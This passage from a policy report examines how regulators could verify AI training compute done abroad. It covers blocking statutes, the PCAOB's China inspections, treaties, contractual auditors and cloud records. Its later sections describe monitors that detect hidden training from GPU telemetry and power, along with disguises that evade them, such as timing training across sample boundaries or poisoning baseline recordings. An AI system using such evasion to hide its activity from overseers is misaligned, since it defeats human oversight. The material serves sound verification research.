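| Switzerland, Criminal Code, Article 271 | Official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil, including gathering evidence | Permission from the Swiss government | Three years in prison, more in serious cases |
| EU, GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data | A treaty, or another ground for transfer in the GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
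| EU, Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU | A treaty, or safeguards in the foreign procedure | Set by each member state |

The Chinese and French laws clearly cover training logs and invoices. Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) applies to all data in the country. It binds multinationals that operate there as well as Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law doesn't identify the authority that gives approval. The maximum fine, as reported in Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), is tiny compared with the cost of a large training run, but losing a business license would be much more damaging.

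French companies must report foreign requests to a government office, SISSE, which gives an opinion on whether the statute applies (*Between a Legal Rock and a Hard Place* describes the procedure). Prosecutors have seldom used the statute. In the best-known conviction, in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000.

Whether someone breaks the Swiss law depends on what they do rather than on the type of record. An engineer in Zurich who compiled scheduler records on the AI Office's orders could commit an offense even if the records contained no secrets. In 2021, Switzerland's highest court upheld a Zurich asset manager's conviction under this law for giving client files to the US Justice Department.

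The EU has a blocking law of its own, so it can hardly object to blocking in principle. Suppose a developer trains in Finland and an American regulator wants the cloud company's utilization records. Under Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the cloud company must prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law, such as the law on trade secrets. Without a treaty, the company can hand over the records only if the American procedure requires a specific, proportionate order with reasons and lets the company challenge that order in court. Article 32 is more flexible than Article 36, because an American regulator that follows a fair procedure can satisfy it without asking a European ministry.

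### China's notices against EU investigations

Since April 2026, the Chinese government has also been able to declare a particular foreign investigation unlawful and forbid anyone to help with it. This power comes from State Council Decree 835, which followed the March 2025 implementing rules for China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The Ministry of Justice has used the power twice, both times against the European Commission.

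The notice of May 15 concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies gave Nuctech an unfair advantage in Europe. It had asked the company's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries for employees' mailboxes, which were on the parent company's servers in China. The notice of August 19 concerned the online retailer JD.com's takeover of Ceconomy, a German retailer. A ministry spokesperson complained of demands for "broad and unnecessary information located in China", according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026).

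According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the JD.com notice restricts the flow of information out of China but is not meant to stop the EU's investigation. The notice doesn't specify which requests are too broad. The ban may also affect suppliers, customers and banks that the Commission asks for help, so a cloud company with records in China would have to worry about it too.

After the ministry issues a notice, Chinese companies can sue anyone who harms them by helping the foreign authority, and officials can order that person to stop, according to the decree's text in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. If the ministry also issues a prohibition order and a company disobeys it, the government can fine the company and restrict its trade and data transfers. It can put foreign companies on a list of "malicious entities" and freeze their assets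 in China. CMS found no public use of either tool by the time of the JD.com notice, and no public example of an exemption.

A request under the AI Act could get the same treatment. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) describes a risk for any foreign regulator that demands data in China without a genuine connection to the case. If the AI Office asked Alibaba for the training logs of a Qwen model sold in Europe, the connection would be fairly strong because Alibaba chose to sell there, but Nuctech had also chosen to sell in Europe. The location of the logs would probably matter more. Both notices concerned information inside China, so logs that Alibaba kept only in Malaysia would be outside Article 36 and probably outside the ministry's reasoning so far. But the decree is vague enough for the ministry to go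 further.

### What the host countries restrict

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have laws that put conditions on sending personal data abroad. None of the six appears to have a general statute against giving technical or commercial records to a foreign regulator. A chip inventory or a table of GPU-hours contains no personal data, so the personal data laws don't restrict it. Logs and invoices contain some names and email addresses, which the company can remove.

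Narrower laws can still keep some records from verifiers. Bank secrecy laws in Malaysia and Singapore would cover a bank's records of the payments for a cluster. The UAE makes it a crime to reveal secrets learned through work, unless the owner of the secret consents. Indonesia requires public bodies to keep their data in the country. Private companies there may store data abroad but must give Indonesian authorities access for supervision and law enforcement, so Indonesian officials could probably see Indosat's records of its Chinese customer even if the EU couldn't. State secrets laws may apply if a government owns or uses the data center, which seems more likely in the Gulf than in Johor.

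A cloud company in Southeast Asia that doesn't want to share its records will therefore usually have to cite the confidentiality clause in its contract with the developer. That clause is a much weaker obstacle than a statute because the developer can waive it, and the AI Office can reasonably ask the developer to do so.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. The idea dates from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in Luxembourg, whose officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

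Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to foreign governments and companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft defines three types of hub. A guest country would run a "Private Hub" itself (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). In an "Extended Hub", a company would run the data center under the guest country's law. In a "Virtual Hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a designated foreign country. Public consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft was still under review in June 2026 (Across Africa News, *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026).

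The effect on a verifier depends on the guest country. Suppose the running example is set in an Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia, with the developer's home country, A, as the guest. Country A's courts could then order disclosure of the logs much as if the machines were at home, which would remove A's main difficulty with training abroad. The EU would gain little unless the guest were a member state. If the guest had a strict blocking statute, that statute might hinder the EU's access to logs in a Saudi data center, even though Saudi Arabia has no such statute. The electricity meter would presumably stay under Saudi law, since the draft covers data and services.

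### How much of a training record the laws catch

A compute total such as 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP identifies nobody, so personal data laws don't restrict it. Article 36 treats it like any other data once it is stored in China, but the article covers only disclosure to foreign "judicial or law enforcement" bodies. It is unclear whether a routine notice to the AI Office counts as such a disclosure. A Chinese developer that wants to sell in Europe has a strong incentive to argue that it doesn't.

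The evidence behind the number is more sensitive than the number itself. Training logs include usernames, which the developer can replace with codes without hindering the verifier. They can also reveal the model's size, its mix of training data and engineering methods that competitors would like to copy. These are trade secrets, but trade secret law exists to protect the owner, so a developer can choose to share its own. It can reasonably ask the verifier to keep the logs confidential, but it has a weak case for withholding them altogether. The same files may contain the cloud company's secrets, such as the design of its network or how often its chips fail, so its consent may be necessary too.

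The developer can't waive state secrets protections. Nuctech cited China's state secrets law, along with the data laws, to resist handing over ordinary employees' emails. The Chinese government could well classify logs showing that a leading laboratory had trained on restricted American chips in Thailand. Redacting the number and type of chips wouldn't help, because the verifier needs that information.

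### When courts order disclosure anyway

American judges have dealt with this conflict for decades, mostly in lawsuits where one side demands documents from abroad. The leading case is *Aérospatiale*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1987. After a French-built plane crashed in Iowa, people who had been on board sued the manufacturers, who refused to hand over documents because the French statute forbade it. The court held that the statute did not stop an American judge from ordering disclosure, and it left judges to weigh the interests on both sides. Many of them use five factors from a footnote in the judgment:

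- how important the records are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the records originated in the United States
- whether the information is available another way
- how far refusal would harm important US interests, or disclosure those of the country that holds the records

Sant (2015), in *Court-Ordered Law Breaking*, reviewed 56 decisions that applied all or most of these factors. The importance of the records favored disclosure in 49 of 54 cases and the specificity of the request in 52 of 56, but the origin of the records favored it in only 6%. Sant concludes that judges are biased toward American procedure, and treats origin as a kind of control group because it leaves them little discretion. Origin isn't a very good control, because unbiased judges would produce a gap too. Records under a foreign blocking law nearly always come from abroad, and litigants have good reason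 to request records that matter. Some of the rulings are still hard to defend, such as one that found a request for hundreds of thousands of emails to be specific.

Sant's figures count individual factors, but final rulings also tend to favor production. US courts "overwhelmingly" order it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Blocking Statutes and Cross-Border Discovery*. It also describes a milder Delaware ruling that let Vivendi, a French media company, try to comply with the French statute. There are exceptions, such as a case against DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, in which a court refused some requests for data in China (HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*).

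Judges look closely at whether the foreign government has ever punished anyone for obeying an American order. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation*, a New York court held that a cryptocurrency foundation had to produce its records even if Chinese privacy law forbade it, partly because the foundation could cite no such punishment (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Court Rejects Chinese Data Privacy Law*). A host government that quietly declines to punish companies caught between two laws therefore weakens its own statute in American courts. China's 2026 notices are at least official evidence that it objects, though so far only to EU investigations.

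Refusal can be expensive even for a company that isn't a party to the lawsuit. In one case Sant describes, a court fined such a bank $10,000 a day for refusing to break foreign financial privacy law, and the bank eventually paid the plaintiffs $250,000.

If the cloud company in the running example were American, a US court would probably order it to produce the allocation records, because a request for 90 days of records on 20,000 chips is specific and the information is hard to get elsewhere. But the records would first have to be relevant to a court case, and no federal law currently requires the developer to report its compute.

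European courts have so far been no more sympathetic. Nuctech's subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's inspection, and its president refused in August 2024, reasoning that companies could otherwise store data abroad to thwart investigations (General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024)). The subsidiaries hadn't shown that they lacked access to the data or that Chinese law stopped them from answering. They also hadn't asked the Chinese authorities for permission or suggested a lawful alternative. The EU's top court rejected their appeal in March 2025 (Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection* (2025)). Both decisions were interim, so they did not settle whether the Commission's demands were lawful.

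A developer that cites a blocking statute to the AI Office should therefore be able to prove that it applied for permission and that the government refused. Even that may not be enough, since Mei (2026) argues in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that neither EU nor Chinese law accepts another government's prohibition as an excuse for not complying. But the General Court's reasoning helps the Office only against the developer, because the AI Act's information requests don't bind cloud companies.

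### Why states block

Some companies use blocking statutes to hide information, but governments pass them for better reasons. In much of continental Europe, gathering evidence is a judge's job, and a foreigner who does it privately is taking over a public function. Sant compares this to foreign countries setting up police or prosecutors in the United States. American requests for evidence can also be extremely broad by the standards of other legal systems. Blocking statutes also give foreign governments more reason to negotiate treaties that offer the host state something in return.

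Southeast Asian countries also have a commercial reason to keep training records within their borders. They sell computing power to both American and Chinese companies, and could lose customers from one country if the other's regulators could read the records. The United States also restricts data flows, through a Justice Department program whose requirements conflict with China's (ComplexDiscovery's *The Data Sovereignty Vise*).

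These reasons are weaker against a narrow request for compute records than against a demand for whole mailboxes. A verifier mostly needs serial numbers, job records and meter readings, and doesn't need anyone's correspondence. A narrow request would also stand a better chance under the Data Act and *Aérospatiale*, and it would avoid the Chinese ministry's main complaint.

### Arranging the evidence in advance

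The simplest remedy is to keep a second copy of the records in another country from the first day of training. Article 36 applies according to where data is stored, so it wouldn't cover a copy in Dublin. If the cloud company recorded ten measurements per chip every minute, at 8 bytes each, the 90-day run would produce about 207 GB, which fits on a portable drive. The rental contract would have to give the developer a right to these records. Developers may still resist, because each copy gives another government a chance to demand it. That could include the United States, whose CLOUD Act covers data that American providers hold abroad.

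If copies can't leave the country, a verifier could read the records there. Financier Worldwide's *Navigating PRC data laws in cross-border disputes* recommends talking to the Chinese authorities early and perhaps inviting the other side's lawyers to China to view the documents. An official would need permission to do this in Switzerland, since Article 271 forbids collecting evidence there without it. Alternatively, a local auditor could read the logs and send out only a summary with the compute total, the number of chips and any inconsistencies. The host government might approve a one-page summary more readily than months of logs, but the verifier would have to trust the auditor.

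Cryptographic hashes would reduce how much the verifier has to take on trust. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the developer sent the AI Office a hash of each day's logs during training, the Office would receive 90 codes that revealed practically nothing about the contents. An auditor who later read the logs in country B could check them against the hashes to confirm that they had not changed. The developer could still log false figures, but it would have to do so day by day during training, before it knew what the Office would ask.

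## Agreements that let foreign inspectors in

A government that forbids companies to hand records to foreign inspectors can also agree to allow it. China did so in 2022, after American inspectors had sought access to accounting files for about 20 years. This is the closest precedent for checking a training run abroad, because a regulator in the country whose market the companies used needed detailed records that another country's government considered sensitive.

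### Twenty years of refusals

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. Its staff choose some of an accounting firm's past audits and read the work papers, which record the auditors' tests and evidence. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, recalled that Congress included foreign firms that audit US-listed companies because exempting them would have left a large loophole.

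More than 50 jurisdictions accepted these inspections, but mainland China and Hong Kong did not. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited access to audit files on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but it stalled because the PCAOB thought it was seeing too little, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Other countries had also restricted access through "gatekeeper laws", which let auditors send their papers to the PCAOB only through a local regulator, according to Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021).

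The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to ban trading in companies if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections of their auditors. The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It affected 15 audit firms and 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

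On August 26, 2022, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) signed a protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry. In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* (2022), Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), listed four Chinese commitments. The PCAOB could inspect any audit it chose, interview any of the auditors' staff, see complete, unredacted work papers, and pass information to the SEC. Inspectors would use "view only" procedures for some sensitive items, such as personal data.

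Neither side published the text of the agreement. The Congressional Research Service compared their public statements and found differences that could have undermined it. The CSRC said that Chinese officials would obtain and transfer all the documents and take part in interviews, and it expected "thorough communications" when the PCAOB planned its inspections. These terms could have led to another arrangement in which officials controlled what inspectors could see.

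### The inspections in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), staff deliberately chose from the types of audit that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits and later added three, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.

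The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also tested whether it could get documents out of China. It requested one transfer midway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The China Securities Regulatory Commission arranged for witnesses to testify on the dates the PCAOB had proposed. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting and investigating audit firms there.

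In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits they reviewed. Such a deficiency means the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion, so it doesn't prove that the company's accounts were wrong. In *Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*, PCAOB chair Erica Williams said she expected a deficiency rate of about 40% across all audits inspected worldwide in 2022. At that rate, a random sample of eight audits would include seven or more deficient ones less than 1% of the time, but these eight were hand-picked. The PCAOB also says first inspections in other countries have produced similar results.

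Inspectors still have access, though there are some doubts about its quality. By September 2025 the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections and had reported critical findings at every firm it inspected in China and Hong Kong. Botic also said that about 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States that year, and that most of them used auditors based outside China. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

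The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, visited mainland China for four days in October 2026 and watched an inspection in Shanghai (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). In 2022 the CSRC said inspectors must work from Hong Kong, so the Shanghai inspection suggests that access has widened. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side still treats complete access as the key to further cooperation.

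### Why China agreed, and what AI verifiers lack

The delisting threat probably mattered most. China had let a memorandum and a pilot program fail, but it signed the protocol within two years of the 2020 law. The threat was credible partly because the United States could carry it out without much harm to itself. The Congressional Research Service put the Chinese companies at about 2.5% of the US market by value. The EU would find it harder to ban a leading AI model that millions of Europeans use at work.

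The threat also put pressure on China, the government that was refusing access, because Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings. In the running example, country B can refuse to admit the AI Office, but the EU can punish only the developer from country A. A closer equivalent would be an EU law that barred new models trained in any country that had refused access for two years. Developers would then have a reason to leave country B, so country B would risk losing its data center customers.

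Such a law would not affect a developer willing to give up the European market. Two weeks before the 2022 protocol, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

The PCAOB could choose files without consulting China because it already knew which audits existed. Companies listed in the US publish audit reports signed by a named accounting firm. Nobody publishes equivalent records of training runs. If country B let the AI Office inspect any run it chose, the Office would first have to find out which runs had taken place there, perhaps by asking the developers it was inspecting.

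The protocol also named the inspector and its Chinese counterparts. The AI Office is the obvious inspector for the EU, although its current powers don't cover a foreign cluster. Country B may have no counterpart, because a ministry that has never regulated training compute may lack the power to collect the records.

Secrecy should be easier to handle. The SEC's chair noted that the PCAOB had used view-only procedures in other jurisdictions. A compute verifier could likewise read the records on site and take away only a summary. Chinese data laws would still require official approval if the records were in China, as they did for audit papers.

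Timing is a bigger problem for AI inspections than for audit inspections. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reviews finished audits, and auditors must keep their work papers for seven years. Scheduler logs may be gone within months, so the agreement must be in place before training starts and require the records to be kept.

### Treaties and memoranda

Governments can already get evidence from abroad through a general procedure called mutual legal assistance. An investigator sends a request to their own justice ministry, which forwards it to the host country's justice ministry. Officials there may need a court order before they collect the records and return them by the same route.

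This process is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, an investigator who asked for records on the first day of the running example would wait until about seven months after training ended. If the host country has joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, other members can ask it to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while a formal request is pending.

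The larger obstacle is that these treaties mostly cover criminal cases, and many require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Reporting a false compute figure under the AI Act leads to an administrative fine, so the AI Office usually couldn't use this procedure. It might be able to if the developer had also committed fraud or smuggled chips.

Memoranda between regulators are quicker to arrange than treaties because they don't need ratification. More than 120 securities regulators have signed a shared memorandum under which each uses its own powers to gather records for the others. But a memorandum usually creates no binding duty, and the host regulator can't share what it has no power to collect. China signed the securities memorandum in 2007 and still withheld audit files. The 2022 protocol succeeded where the 2013 memorandum had failed, but probably not because of its legal form,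 since both were agreements between regulators rather than treaties.

### What governments have agreed on AI

Government AI institutes cooperate mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tencent reportedly rents its clusters in two of these countries, Japan and Australia. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf states were not founding members.

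The members compare methods and test models together, for example in different languages or as agents. These exercises examine finished models, so they reveal little about how much compute a developer used. The network also has no power to enter a data center. Agreements made by individual institutes also focus on testing models. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and the American institute later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models.

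Recent trade and technology deals include more provisions on data centers, but most of these concern who may use the chips. When the United States and the UAE announced the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, they said they would regulate access to its computing power and check who the customers were. The UAE also promised to prevent the diversion of American technology. The US–Saudi AI partnership of November 2025 likewise provides access to American systems with protections for the technology. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025.

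These commitments could produce useful customer records. But as far as their public texts and summaries show, none of the deals gives a foreign official the right to enter a data center and measure a training run.

The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, generally prevents either side from requiring companies to keep data or use computing facilities on its own territory. A cloud company in Singapore could therefore store a copy of its scheduler logs in Europe without breaking a localization rule, though the agreement doesn't require it to.

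### Auditors who enter by contract

A private auditor can sometimes enter a building that a foreign regulator can't. The developer in the running example could hire an accounting or engineering firm and include a right of access for the firm in its contract with the cloud company. The cloud company would need similar permission from its landlord. The auditor could then make the physical checks that the AI Office can't, and watch an engineer export the scheduler records.

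The auditor visits at the companies' invitation and exercises no state power. Country B can still forbid the visit, but under most countries' laws the auditor wouldn't need a treaty or special permission. The law is less clear if a regulator directs the auditor's work, and in Switzerland such work could be a crime.

European financial law already uses such agreements. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to include audit rights in their contracts with technology providers that support critical functions. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must be able to inspect the provider and copy relevant documents. The law also allows European supervisors to inspect the most important providers' sites outside the EU, but only if the provider consents and the local authority has been notified and doesn't object.

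A similar clause would suit the AI Act well. The EU could require any developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP to rent chips only under contracts that allow audits and preserve records. The developer would then have to find a cloud company willing to accept those terms. Large cloud companies already accept such terms for European banks. Smaller ones might refuse, but they would lose a valuable order if the developer needed 20,000 chips for 90 days.

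One weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Hong Kong inspections found that firms from two of the world's largest accounting networks had signed audit opinions without enough evidence, despite long-established professional standards. Compute auditors don't even have comparable standards yet, and the developer could show them a cluster of its choosing while training elsewhere.

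A regulator could reduce that risk by inspecting the auditors, as the PCAOB does. If the AI Act required auditors to keep their work papers in the EU, the AI Office could read them without entering country B. It could also choose which audits to review, and it could ban careless firms from future work. If country B had a blocking statute, the statute might still stop the auditor from taking the papers out.

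The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will be an early test of outside audits. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards exist.

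It is unclear whether the audits will cover foreign sites. They could matter in the Gulf, where OpenAI plans to use the Abu Dhabi campus and xAI, now part of SpaceX, has a data center project in Saudi Arabia. An auditor appointed by OpenAI could ask for the company's own records from Abu Dhabi, but would need permission from Oracle and G42, OpenAI's partners there, to inspect the machines.

An audit of internal controls might also check only that OpenAI has a sound procedure for adding up its compute. To test the total, the auditor would have to compare it with chip counts and job records from each site, including those abroad. The six companies include no Chinese developers, so the accord's audits wouldn't cover the reported training in Southeast Asia.

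## Cloud providers' billing and usage records

A verifier who can't get an auditor into a foreign data center may still be able to read the cloud company's records of what the developer rented there. Cloud companies keep these records to bill customers and find faults, so the records exist even where no law requires anyone to report training compute.

### What a cloud company records, and for how long

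The cloud company in the running example has the contract, the invoices, and readings of power draw and network traffic. If it runs the scheduler, it also has the allocation records. It meters the data entering and leaving the cluster, because providers sometimes charge for it.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew on interviews with six providers, found that billing and cluster-level records were standard in 2024. Some providers also recorded how busy each chip was.

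A multinational company normally runs one billing system for the whole group, so its headquarters should have the contract and invoices even if a local subsidiary signed the deal.

Tax and accounting laws commonly require companies to keep invoices for five to ten years. Cloud companies mostly set their own retention periods for machine records and rarely publish them. They usually delete the most detailed records first. Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service, for example, has long kept one-minute readings for 15 days and hourly ones for 15 months. On that schedule, the one-minute readings from the first 75 days of the running example would be gone by the time training ended. The hourly averages would still show that the chips were busy but would hide most of the short-term patterns that distinguish training from other work.

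### From a bill to a compute range

The bill in the running example is for 43.2 million GPU-hours. If every chip had run at its 16-bit peak for every hour, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. No real run gets close to that, so a verifier has to assume a range of utilization rates.

| Utilization | Total if all the hours went to one model | Share of the hours needed to pass 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
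| 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 22% |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16% |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 13% |
| 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.5% |

The number format can matter more than the utilization. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which raises the ceiling to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. To pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York, the developer would need an implausible 65% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 33% in 8-bit. The verifier therefore can't rule out a run above the threshold without asking which format the developer used.

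Bills are most useful for ruling customers out. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit, or 1.4 million in 8-bit, even with the chips running at full speed. A customer that bought fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours from a provider can't have passed the threshold with that provider alone. At $3 an hour, that many hours would cost about $4 million, so a regulator could ignore every H100 customer that spent less, which would exclude nearly all of them.

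For the remaining customers, the main problem is that verifiers can't tell from the bill how the hours were divided between training and other work. The developer in the example could have used all 43.2 million hours to train one model, or it could have trained six unrelated models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and used the remaining 12% of the hours to answer users' questions. It would have to notify the European Commission only in the first case.

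The contract gives some indication of whether the developer is training models or only serving users. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats an order for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network as a sign of large-scale training, and a company that only wants to serve users can generally manage with smaller clusters. Such an order is a reason to question the developer, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained one large model. Verifiers can use chip counters to measure utilization instead of assuming it, though the measured total is still only an upper limit for any single model.

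### Telling training from other work

Training and inference (running a finished model) put different loads on a chip. Both involve a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the model's parameters. A classifier (software that sorts activity into categories) can look for these extra steps.

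*Governing Through the Cloud* cites earlier classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Experiments in 2026 included people who were trying to hide their workloads.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses once-a-second readings from nine standard counters on Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that weren't training, so a provider would want to see a consistent pattern over hours before reporting a customer.

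They then tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who had studied the classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that neither looked like training. Against new disguises of this type, the classifier detected 43% to 87% of training. It detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, but no test used more than eight chips.

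This method suits an honest cloud company monitoring a customer, because the company can control the software that reads the counters. If the cloud company is hiding something, it can forge the readings. A verifier would then need tamper-resistant chips or a separate sensor.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a separate sensor, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 (a successor to the H100). They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, and their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Most attempts to disguise the work failed, but the best one mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip during each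 update raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises used to hide training from the sensor also slowed the training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days on the same chips. Even the shorter delay would add about 17 million GPU-hours to the developer's bill, or $50 million at $3 an hour.

A verifier can also record the power signature of permitted work and flag anything that departs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator can sabotage the method by running training while the verifier is recording the permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings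 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, without raising any alarm on permitted work.

Both probe experiments needed access to an individual chip's cables. A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. During large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could try to hide a run by varying the amount of work between pauses, but even against the most effective version of this disguise, the detector caught 87% of runs within a day. In small tests, that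 version also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data, so they need confirmation in a real data center. Other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also trigger the detector, and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The meter would also have to take at least two readings a second, but electricity meters used for billing typically record averages over 15 minutes or more, which erase the rhythm.

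Power readings are better for identifying the type of work than for measuring the amount. From separate tests on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a meter alone could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in their declared format. With all the extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the 20,000 H100s, the developer could still hide about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly enough to train a model at the EU threshold.

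Researchers have tested network traffic less thoroughly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that traffic within a server is probably not a good way to distinguish training from inference, because both spread work over several chips. Traffic leaving the cluster may be more informative, since a chatbot service constantly sends answers to users while a training run needs little contact with the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture all traffic between a data center and the outside world, but does not test how well such data identifies training. The traffic totals that providers already meter could at least help check a developer's claim that a cluster spent 90 days serving the public.

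Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference wouldn't produce the total the EU asks for. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data with a model, although the chips are running inference at the time. Reinforcement learning also alternates between generating answers and updating the model. Ansari warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. A verifier would need the scheduler's job names and the developer's explanation as well as the sensor readings.

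### Who can demand the records

The most useful law for reaching a cloud company's records abroad is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it during a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires providers to disclose customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. If the cloud company in the running example were American, storing the scheduler logs in country B wouldn't by itself protect them from disclosure.

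The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that the CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power to acquire data and brought no new companies under US jurisdiction. Investigators still need a valid order under existing law. To read the contents of a customer's files, such as training logs on rented storage, they need a warrant, which requires evidence of a specific crime.

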